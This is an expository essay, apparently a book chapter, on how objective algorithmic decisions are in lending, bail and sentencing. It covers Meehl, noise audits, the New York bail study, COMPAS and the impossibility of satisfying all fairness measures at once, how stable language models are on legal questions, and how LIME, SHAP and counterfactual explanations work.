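In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies. Each study compared experts' predictions with a statistical formula's predictions of the same outcome, such as students' grades or whether prisoners would break their parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

William Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such studies from psychology and medicine. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* concludes that the formal method is "almost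 invariably equal to or superior" to the expert.

This evidence is unusually consistent for a question about human judgement, but it doesn't favour opaque models. Grove and Meehl count any formal procedure as mechanical, including a simple equation. These studies therefore support the lender's points table as much as they support its network.

Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we know that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for the injury. However, people may mistake a fact that is merely striking for one that justifies overruling the formula.

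### Noise

Experts also disagree with one another. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the term "noise" for unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases, and their book *Noise* (2021) describes how to measure it. In a noise audit, an organisation gives several professionals the same cases and compares their answers. Executives at one insurance company expected two of their underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same risk, but the audit found a median difference of 55%. For example, one underwriter might set a premium of 9,500 dollars and another 16,700.

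The book also describes a study from 1981 in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 invented cases. The judges all agreed on whether to send the defendant to prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by 3.8 years on average. Real courts show similar variation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though courts assigned the cases at random. Over many cases, random assignment gives each judge a similar mix, so the differences must come largely from the judges.

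To measure noise, nobody needs to know the right answer. To find out whether a rule would do better than the judges, someone does. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a set of judgements into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average judgement and the right answer, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right sentence for some crime is five years, and judges give seven on average with a standard deviation of three. Their average squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. A rule that always gave seven years would reduce this to 4. A rule that always gave nine years would also have no noise, but its average squared error would be 16, which is worse than the judges' 13.

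Consistency therefore makes decisions more accurate only if the rule is not too inaccurate. People disagree about what the right criminal sentence is, so a noise audit can show that judges sentence inconsistently without showing that a particular rule would improve their sentences.

### The New York bail study

Bail decisions are easier to check because they depend mainly on a prediction that later turns out to be right or wrong. The best-known comparison of judges and an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). Three of these researchers also co-wrote the argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect. The team used New York City cases in which judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and trained a model to predict which defendants would misbehave. They measured misbehavior mainly by whether a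 defendant failed to appear in court. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, so it was far harder to read than a points table.

The main difficulty was again the selective labels problem, since nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers couldn't assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a gang tattoo.

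The researchers avoided much of this problem because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 fail to appear. The researchers can rank the lenient judge's 900 by the model's predictions and pretend to jail the riskiest 100. If 50 of these failed to appear, only 85 failures remain among the other 800. Using the model's ranking would then release as many people as the strict judge did, with 27 fewer failures to appear, and this calculation uses only observed outcomes.

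The method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how the unrecorded facts might matter for them. They estimated that using the model could reduce crime, in their broad sense, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities would also have fallen.

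According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges did especially badly with high-risk defendants. They tended to release risky people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the current charge was serious. Strict judges drew the extra people they jailed from all levels of predicted risk, rather than simply jailing the next most dangerous.

The researchers also trained a model to predict what judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. It copied the judges' general habits, including their mistakes, yet it reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it left out the variation in their decisions from case to case. This suggests that much of that variation was noise rather than insight.

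Rambachan (2024), as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and reached a narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where they made these mistakes was clearly better. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on how bad one considers it to jail someone needlessly.

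### When judges can overrule the score

The simulated gains assume that the algorithm decides, but in practice judges receive a score and decide how to use it. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. The guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for those just below it. These offenders were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

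Overall, nonviolent offenders were as likely to be incarcerated as before. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that they reoffended less, although judges had shifted prison time towards people with high scores. Age was a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the formula gave them high scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. Adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

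This leniency is an error only if the sole aim of sentencing is to prevent crime. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. On this view, a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same risk score are not like cases, and a judge who sentences them differently may be consistent. In the final version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but sentences for young people would have increased.

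Stevenson and Doleac suspect that, for the same reason, research on bail has overestimated judges' mistakes. Later evidence suggests this is at most part of the explanation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city on the US East Coast who receive an algorithm's recommendations and often overrule them. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This separates a judge's leniency from her skill at predicting.

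Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. On average, their decisions raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The results were similar for defendants of different ages. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have been good at recognising Meehl's broken legs, since they used relevant facts that the algorithm did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges paid too much attention to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

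A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a less favourable picture of the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge had to choose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant without a deposit. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of cases in which the judge made the recommended choice from 69.9% to 75.5%, but did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

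The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, because they would have required cash bail from more people who would have returned to court and committed no crime. These are interim results from one county, but random assignment makes them more trustworthy than most evidence on the subject.

The trial doesn't contradict the New York study, because the New York model was more complex and no judge ever used it. But it does show that algorithms don't always predict better than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six bail risk tools, which found that they distinguished riskier defendants from safer ones with scores of 0.64 to 0.73. The score is roughly the probability that a tool assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defendant who later misbehaves than to one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. The tools therefore predict better than chance,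 but they make many mistakes. If they count new arrests, they also miss unreported crimes, and the number of arrests depends partly on where the police have been looking.

Giving judges a score may not make them more consistent with one another either. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases, perhaps because it protected judges from blame if the defendant committed a violent crime. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, so a defendant's bail decision may depend on whether her judge trusts the tool, which would be a new source of noise.

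### One error in many places

Even if everyone obeyed the tool, consistency would have a drawback that a noise audit cannot detect. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one in ten applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes were independent, all five would refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all used the same model, all five would refuse one in ten, even though each lender's accuracy would be the same.

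Real lenders look at much the same records, so their mistakes are never fully independent and the contrast is less extreme. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary rule at one company need not wrong anyone, but becomes a serious moral problem when the same rule shuts a person out of a large part of a market. Although noise is a nuisance for each lender, it gives rejected applicants a chance of approval elsewhere.

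Agreement among the five lenders would also prove little. Douglas points out that results from several methods support each other only if the methods don't share a source of error. An applicant refused by all five banks may conclude that she really is a bad risk, when the same error caused all five refusals.

Conversely, equally accurate models can disagree. Suppose the lender trains two networks on the same data, starting from different random numbers. Each gets 90 of 1,000 applications wrong, but only 40 of those applications are the same. Each network makes 50 mistakes that the other avoids, so they disagree about 100 applicants. Accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either network. Whichever one it picks, it will treat those 100 people consistently, but picking the other would have reversed all 100 decisions.

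Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare being assigned a judge to a lottery. Here the lender has held a single lottery in advance for all applicants. This is better than a new draw for each applicant in one respect, because applicants with identical records get identical results. But the result is still hard to call objective for the 100 applicants, any of whom might reasonably want to cite the other network in an appeal.

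### Whether language models are consistent

A points table or an ordinary network always gives the same output for the same numbers, but language models, which lawyers and judges have begun to consult, may not. A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Developers can make it always choose the most probable piece, but small rounding differences in the calculations can still change the answer.

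In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme measured how consistently language models answered 500 questions based on real court cases. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which party should win. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the settings that should have made their answers most repeatable. All three sometimes favoured a different party when asked the same question again.

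A model's answers also vary with the wording of the question. In 2024 a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping" in the ordinary sense of the word. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen describe the hope behind such experiments as a false promise: that a model can supply evidence of what legal words mean and so leave judges fewer subjective choices. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Not ready for the bench* and found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a completely different conclusion about what a text covers. A speaker at a Harvard Law School discussion of whether ChatGPT can replace judges blamed such variation on "inherently random and arbitrary choices" in the design of language models.

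Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 tests, and the newer ones may well be steadier. But the tests also expose a difference between repeatability, which means giving the same answer to the same text, and treating like cases alike. The two coincide in a points table because an applicant can only be entered as three numbers. A language model might be given text saying that she "missed one payment in 2023" or that she "has fallen behind on a loan in the past". To treat like cases alike, the model must also give the same answer to both descriptions.

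Other experiments seem to show that language models are more consistent than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 US federal judges. It concerned an appeal in an invented international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges.

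If a defendant's likeability is irrelevant, GPT-4o treated like cases alike and the judges did not. But perhaps the judges saw a difference that mattered. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes an article that allows both readings, the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom". In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which discusses their experiment, Posner and Saran recommend using AI to support judges rather than replicate them. Their result shows which facts influenced the model on average, so a model could pass this test and still decide differently when someone rewords the appeal.

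*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' sentencing with judges'. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the study uses the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to it than the judges did. The study suggests that properly prompted models can give more accurate sentences.

That conclusion depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6, and the judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that outputs 7 differs from it by one year. If the right sentence is 6, the model is more accurate than four of the five judges, but if it is 3, the model is less accurate than three of them. Averaging removes much of the noise in the judges' decisions but keeps any bias they share, and a model that stays close to the average will keep that bias too.

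In the Dane County research, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a language model's predictions with what defendants actually did. They gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the same information that the Public Safety Assessment uses, and turned off random word selection so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The model was less accurate than the judge and would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Llama 3 is now an old model, and a better one might be more accurate, but randomness did not cause its errors.

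A lender could reduce the variation by describing each applicant in five different ways and taking the majority answer. If the model approves three descriptions and rejects two, the applicant gets a loan, and the lender learns that her case is close. But a majority can't correct a mistake that the model makes under every description. To catch such a mistake in Llama 3, someone would have had to compare its answers with cases in which defendants were released without paying bail and returned to court.

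## Objectivity as neutrality

A model can be consistent and accurate without being impartial between people or free of values, because its developers had to decide what it should predict and which mistakes matter most.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Johnson cites a 2018 survey in which 40% of people thought algorithms could make decisions without human bias. She distinguishes three things this could mean. The crudest is that no values influence a program, because code is mathematics and data are facts. This is false, since data about people reflect past injustice. A more careful version is that engineers do the best they can with imperfect data and add no values of their own. The most ambitious is that an ideal engineer, with no prejudices and no employer to please, could build a value-free program. Johnson thinks even this is impossible.

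### Choices before the first score

The lender made several choices before its network scored anyone. For example, it could have trained the network to predict whether borrowers repay or how much profit they bring in. A borrower who often pays late but always repays may bring in more fees than one who pays on time, so the two networks would rank these borrowers differently.

The lender also needed a proxy for repayment. A woman who lost her job in March, fell 90 days behind and caught up by December is a defaulter if the lender counts everyone who falls that far behind, but a good payer if it counts only the loans it wrote off. Courts use new arrests as a proxy for new crimes, and the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care.

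The choice of whom to collect data on also matters. Johnson gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not take into account that women's bodies process the drug differently on average, and the recommended dose was the same for everyone. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should take, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Assuming that one dose would suit everyone was enough to cause this, even without any dislike of women.

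Finally, someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and how sure the lender must be before it lends.

### What a wrong refusal costs

Inductive risk is the risk of error that people accept when they act on uncertain evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of his example, engineers should demand much stronger evidence that a buckle works if it is for a seat belt than if it is for a trouser belt. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) apply the idea to lending in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain probability of repayment has decided how much risk of error to accept, which they call an ethical decision.

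Suppose the lender gains 1,000 if the borrower repays a loan and loses 4,000 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of repayment is p, the lender's expected gain is 1,000 × p and its expected loss is 4,000 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.8, so a lender that considers only its own money lends when p is at least 0.8.

But refusing someone who would have repaid also harms that person, who may have to borrow at a higher rate or give up a job that requires a car. Suppose the lender counts this harm as 2,000. Accepting a good payer is then worth 3,000, the 1,000 the lender earns plus the 2,000 of harm it avoids. The lender should now lend whenever 3,000 × p is at least 4,000 × (1 − p), which means whenever p is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. An applicant with a probability of 0.7 gets a loan under the second rule but not the first, even though the model and the facts about her are the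 same.

With the lower threshold, the lender can expect to lose 500 on this applicant, because the expected gain is 700 (0.7 × 1,000) and the expected loss is 1,200 (0.3 × 4,000). Someone has to bear that loss, perhaps other borrowers through higher interest. A lender could reasonably object to lending at a loss, but a threshold of 0.8 isn't neutral either, because it gives no weight to the harm to refused applicants.

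A lender that tried to avoid the question by making as few mistakes as possible would lend whenever the predicted probability of repayment was 0.5 or more. That rule treats a default and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, which hardly any lender believes they are.

Comparisons of accuracy have the same problem, because error counts alone do not show which model is better. Suppose the network's 90 mistakes per 1,000 applications are 60 defaults and 30 wrongful refusals, while the points table's 120 mistakes are 20 defaults and 100 wrongful refusals. If only the lender's money counts, the network's mistakes cost 270,000 and the table's cost 180,000, so the less accurate model is better. If each wrongful refusal also counts as 2,000 of harm to the applicant, the totals are 330,000 and 380,000, and the network is better.

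### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute about an algorithm's impartiality concerns COMPAS, the program whose score the judge cited in the Loomis case. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who reoffended, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk.

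Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with that rating were about equally likely to reoffend. Other researchers found that this was also true of individual scores, a property statisticians call calibration. COMPAS also does not use race as an input.

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS, because they asked different questions. ProPublica looked at the people who did not reoffend and counted how many had been rated high-risk, while Northpointe looked at the people rated high-risk and counted how many reoffended. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about ProPublica's question, but the answer to Northpointe's is more useful to a judge, who sees the score without knowing what the defendant will do.

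### Why the two measures conflict

It would be natural to ask the company to satisfy both measures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is generally impossible when one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof rests on an identity that connects four quantities:

- the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends
- the precision, which is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend
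- the miss rate, which is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk
- the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk

The identity is

false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The first factor is the number of reoffenders divided by the number of non-reoffenders. The second is the number of people wrongly rated high-risk divided by the number rightly rated high-risk. The third is the share of reoffenders rightly rated high-risk. When the three are multiplied, the number of reoffenders and the number rightly rated high-risk cancel. This leaves the number wrongly rated high-risk divided by the number of non-reoffenders, which is the false-positive rate.

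Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in two groups of 600 people each. The base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 210 | 84 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 140 | 56 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 300 | 480 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 12% |

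The tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders. Yet among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B. This difference follows from the groups' base rates of reoffending, without anyone having programmed it.

The Broward County data cover 3,696 Black defendants, with a base rate of 51%, and 2,454 white defendants, with a base rate of 39%. The identity implies that even if precision and miss rates had been equal for the two groups, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

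A developer can still choose which inequality to accept. One option is to keep precision equal and also equalise the false-positive rates, letting the miss rates differ. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Another option is to equalise both error rates and let precision differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. She thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but two defendants with the same estimated risk could then get different ratings because they belong to different groups.

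Impartiality between persons therefore has at least two meanings that can conflict. A court can apply the same cut-off to everyone, or it can make sure that innocent behaviour protects people equally well whatever their group. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, agrees with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that the choice between such measures is a moral one, which mathematics cannot settle. He adds that American discrimination law mainly concerns how someone decides, and much less whether the results are balanced, so adjusting a program to balance its results is legally risky. But he distinguishes dropping a program because of its results from designing the next one, and thinks the law is more permissive about the first.

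The same conflict arises when people make the predictions. A judge who predicts reoffending by instinct also has a precision, a miss rate and a false-positive rate, and the identity applies to her as much as to COMPAS. Skeem and Lowenkamp make the same point in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, a study of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision.

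How much the conflict matters also depends on what happens to people rated high-risk. A false positive is a serious harm if it keeps someone in jail, but the person has much less to complain about if it gets them help finding work.

The base rates may mislead, since arrest records miss many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures according to which American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%, although the groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool trained on these records could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate the difference in crime between the groups.

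### Whether values can be kept out

Philosophers of science had argued about such choices long before COMPAS. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) argues that where errors have consequences outside science, scientists should consider those consequences even at internal stages of their research. She illustrates this with studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. She rejects the traditional view that social and moral values may influence what scientists study and how others use the results, but not what scientists conclude from the evidence. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) applies similar arguments to machine learning, concluding that developers cannot avoid trade-offs that reflect values and that learned models are therefore value-laden in much the same way as human decisions.

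In a well-known 1956 reply, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The lender's network could likewise output 0.7 and leave the threshold to a committee. Northpointe's guide for practitioners similarly treats the score as the first of five steps and leaves the interpretation to the people handling the case.

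Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 0.7 must accept that 0.7 is the right figure, and that this judgement could also be wrong. For example, the lender may have records of only 20 similar borrowers, of whom 14 repaid. The observed rate is 0.7, but a standard statistical margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 0.85, which includes both thresholds. Somebody has to decide whether 20 borrowers are enough, and the answer should depend on what is at stake for the applicant. Jeffrey's defenders answer that a probability only expresses a degree of confidence and that no one has to accept anything.

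Johnson leaves that dispute open. She points out that most programs in use sort people into categories rather than only reporting probabilities, and this requires a threshold. Scores also tend to influence judges, whatever the guide recommends. The label "high-risk" itself depends on values. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to detect a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. On the lowest estimate, a court should flag defendants whose risk is above about 28%, and on the highest, those above about 6%. Whether it should flag a defendant with a 15% risk therefore depends on which estimate it accepts.

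Jeffrey's proposal is still useful because it would keep the estimate separate from the decision. But a lender that publishes only probabilities has still made earlier choices, such as whether to count the woman who caught up by December as a defaulter.

Johnson's second, more ambitious argument addresses developers who might say that they choose models only for accuracy and simplicity, which seem to be purely scientific aims. She replies that preferring these aims itself needs a justification, and that in an unequal society they can carry social values. The simplicity of a single dose of Ambien, for instance, depended on treating men's bodies as the standard.

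Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers this conclusion too hasty. His example is a neural network from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers knew that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in others, and they built this knowledge into the network so that it would recognise new digits more accurately. Their reason concerned shapes rather than society. They made other choices for convenience. The training procedure could not minimise the number of mistakes directly, because that number does not change smoothly as the parameters change, so they used squared error instead.

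Sterkenburg agrees that developers inevitably make some choices on grounds other than evidence, and notes that philosophers generally consider inductive risk the strongest argument for this. His criticism usefully corrects the blanket statement that everything in machine learning is value-laden, which does not distinguish the use of squared error from the decision to count a refused applicant's loss as zero. Applicants have reason to argue about the second choice rather than the first.

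### Stating the values openly

*From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) describes how Douglas reconciles objectivity with the view that every decision system involves values. Values may play an indirect role, by determining how much evidence is enough, but they must not contradict the evidence. The lender may lend at 0.57 because it cares about wrongly refused applicants, but it must not report a probability of 0.85 for an applicant whose records support 0.7, even to help her. This rule preserves a modest kind of objectivity, since people with different values could still agree on the estimate.

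Johnson thinks developers should make some of these choices explicit. Her example is a method by James Johndrow and Kristian Lum that adjusts risk scores so that they have the same distribution for Black and white defendants. They chose this measure because nobody has data on actual crime, and rearrests reflect bias in the justice system. They say openly that policymakers and ethicists should examine the choice. If no algorithm is value-free, the adjustment can't be dismissed as political interference with a neutral instrument.

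Johnson does not recommend the same measure everywhere. Women commit fewer crimes than men, so it would probably be wrong to force men's and women's scores to be equal. She suggests that experts in the particular setting review such decisions, perhaps through something like the ethics boards that approve medical research.

An algorithm can have a real advantage over a loan officer because its values can be stated openly. The loan officer also has some threshold, but she may not know what it is, and it may change during an afternoon. With an algorithm, the lender can publish that it counts a wrongful refusal as a loss of 2,000, and consumer groups can argue that 2,000 is too little. Pamuk wants officials to defend this kind of choice in public. The figure may seem more precise than it is, since no market sets a price on being refused a loan, but people can dispute a stated figure more easily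 than an unstated attitude.

The advantage covers only the values that someone has stated. With a neural network, a lender can publish its threshold and its definition of default while the effect of an applicant's address remains unknown. A lender also has little reason to volunteer that it counts an applicant's loss as zero, particularly if she already believes a computer treats everyone fairly.

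### Whether people blame algorithms less

People who wrongly believe that algorithms are neutral may put up with discrimination from an algorithm that they would not accept from a person. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, tested this in eight studies. In most of them, participants read about a company that hired almost no women. Half learned that a personnel specialist had systematically given women lower ratings, and half that an algorithm had.

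In the first study, 240 Americans rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 out of 100 and the specialist's at 25, although both had done the same thing. They also rated the algorithm as less discriminatory (80, compared with 89 for the specialist) and less prejudiced (54, compared with 72). In the second study, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. The researchers had enlarged the sample to about 800 after finding no significant difference in outrage among the first 240 people, which is a reason for caution. However, five further experiments found the same effect, although it was small in one with about 1,500 people in Britain.

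Among Norwegian technology workers, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at an algorithm and at a human, while those who considered themselves less knowledgeable showed no difference.

Lower outrage at an algorithm may be reasonable. An algorithm doesn't dislike women, and people were less outraged largely because they attributed less prejudice to it. The harm would come if people also excused the company, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the third study, before people heard of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company for using an algorithm than for using a person. After they heard of it, they were about equally outraged whether an algorithm or a person was responsible. In another study, however, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

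Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people are less likely to suspect algorithms of bias, even if they belong to a group that faces discrimination, because they believe algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone. This belief leads them to endorse the stereotypes behind the discrimination and makes them less willing to act against it. For example, if an algorithm rates women lower, a woman who thinks it is neutral may conclude that women are worse at the job.

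Some experiments find that people are lenient with algorithms, but in one that used predictions of loan repayment, people considered a statistical model less fair than a human analyst who made identical predictions. Biased errors tended to widen the gap. People's reactions seem to depend on whether they are judging motives, the fairness of a procedure or the organisation behind it.

Public bodies do not seem to escape responsibility by using algorithms. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But respondents held an organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. People may therefore blame a city less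 for the same discrimination if it bought the software, even if its own officials chose the threshold.

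## What explanations of an opaque model can show

A lender can use a post-hoc method to find out how its network uses an applicant's address. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual search. All three run altered applications through the network and record how the score changes, but they alter the applications and summarise the results differently, so they can give different explanations of the same refusal.

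### From altered applications to an explanation

LIME assumes that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of any one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain a refusal, the software

1. makes perhaps 5,000 randomly altered copies of the application
2. gets the network's score for each copy
3. gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original
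4. finds the weighted sum of a few inputs that best fits these scores.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. If a missed payment has a weight of −9, then among similar applicants, the network's score is about nine points lower for those who have missed a payment than for those who haven't.

Explanations can help developers find flaws that are not apparent from a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It was right 94% of the time, but the words that affected its predictions included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a quirk of the data.

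Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that if a model behaves erratically even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The software can at least measure and report how well the sum fits. Because the copies are random, a second run may produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty.

An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the applicant's score over every order in which the inputs could be added. Until an input is added, the software substitutes values from other applicants. Lundberg and Lee, whose version is known as SHAP, prove that this is the only way of assigning shares to inputs that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes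 so that the input contributes more.

A counterfactual search repeatedly adjusts a copy of the application. In Wachter and colleagues' method, the software minimises a penalty based on how far the copy's score is from the target and how far the copy is from the real application. The software gradually gives more weight to the first distance until the copy passes. Repeating the search from different starting points can produce several counterfactuals.

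Which change counts as smallest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies. The applicant with 16 points needed either 8,000 more in income or two more years in her job. If incomes typically differ from the median by 10,000 and time in the job by four years, the distances are 0.8 and 0.5, and the software recommends waiting two years. If time in the job typically differs by only one year, the distance for waiting rises to 2, and the software recommends a higher income instead.

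Wachter and colleagues tried the counterfactual search on a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. Early runs produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and a race of 0.3 for another, although the data coded race only as 0 or 1. When they allowed only those two values, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change their race, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race does not show that race made no difference.

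### Ten points for two facts

Suppose the network adds 10 points to an applicant's score only if she has a high income and has held her job for a long time. If she meets both conditions, how many of the 10 points are due to her income?

Shapley values split the bonus equally, as they did the 12-point penalty for a missed payment and a short time in the job. Compared with someone who has neither advantage, she gets 5 points for each input. But if we remove one input at a time, each is worth 10 points.

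Both calculations are correct, but they serve different purposes. An applicant who is thinking of changing jobs needs to know that she would lose 10 points, and a share of 5 would mislead her. The equal split is a more natural way to divide credit. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, asked 34 people about a patient whose risk score rose from an average of 20 to 80 because she had both a cough and a fever. The most common answer was to give each symptom 30 of the 60 points.

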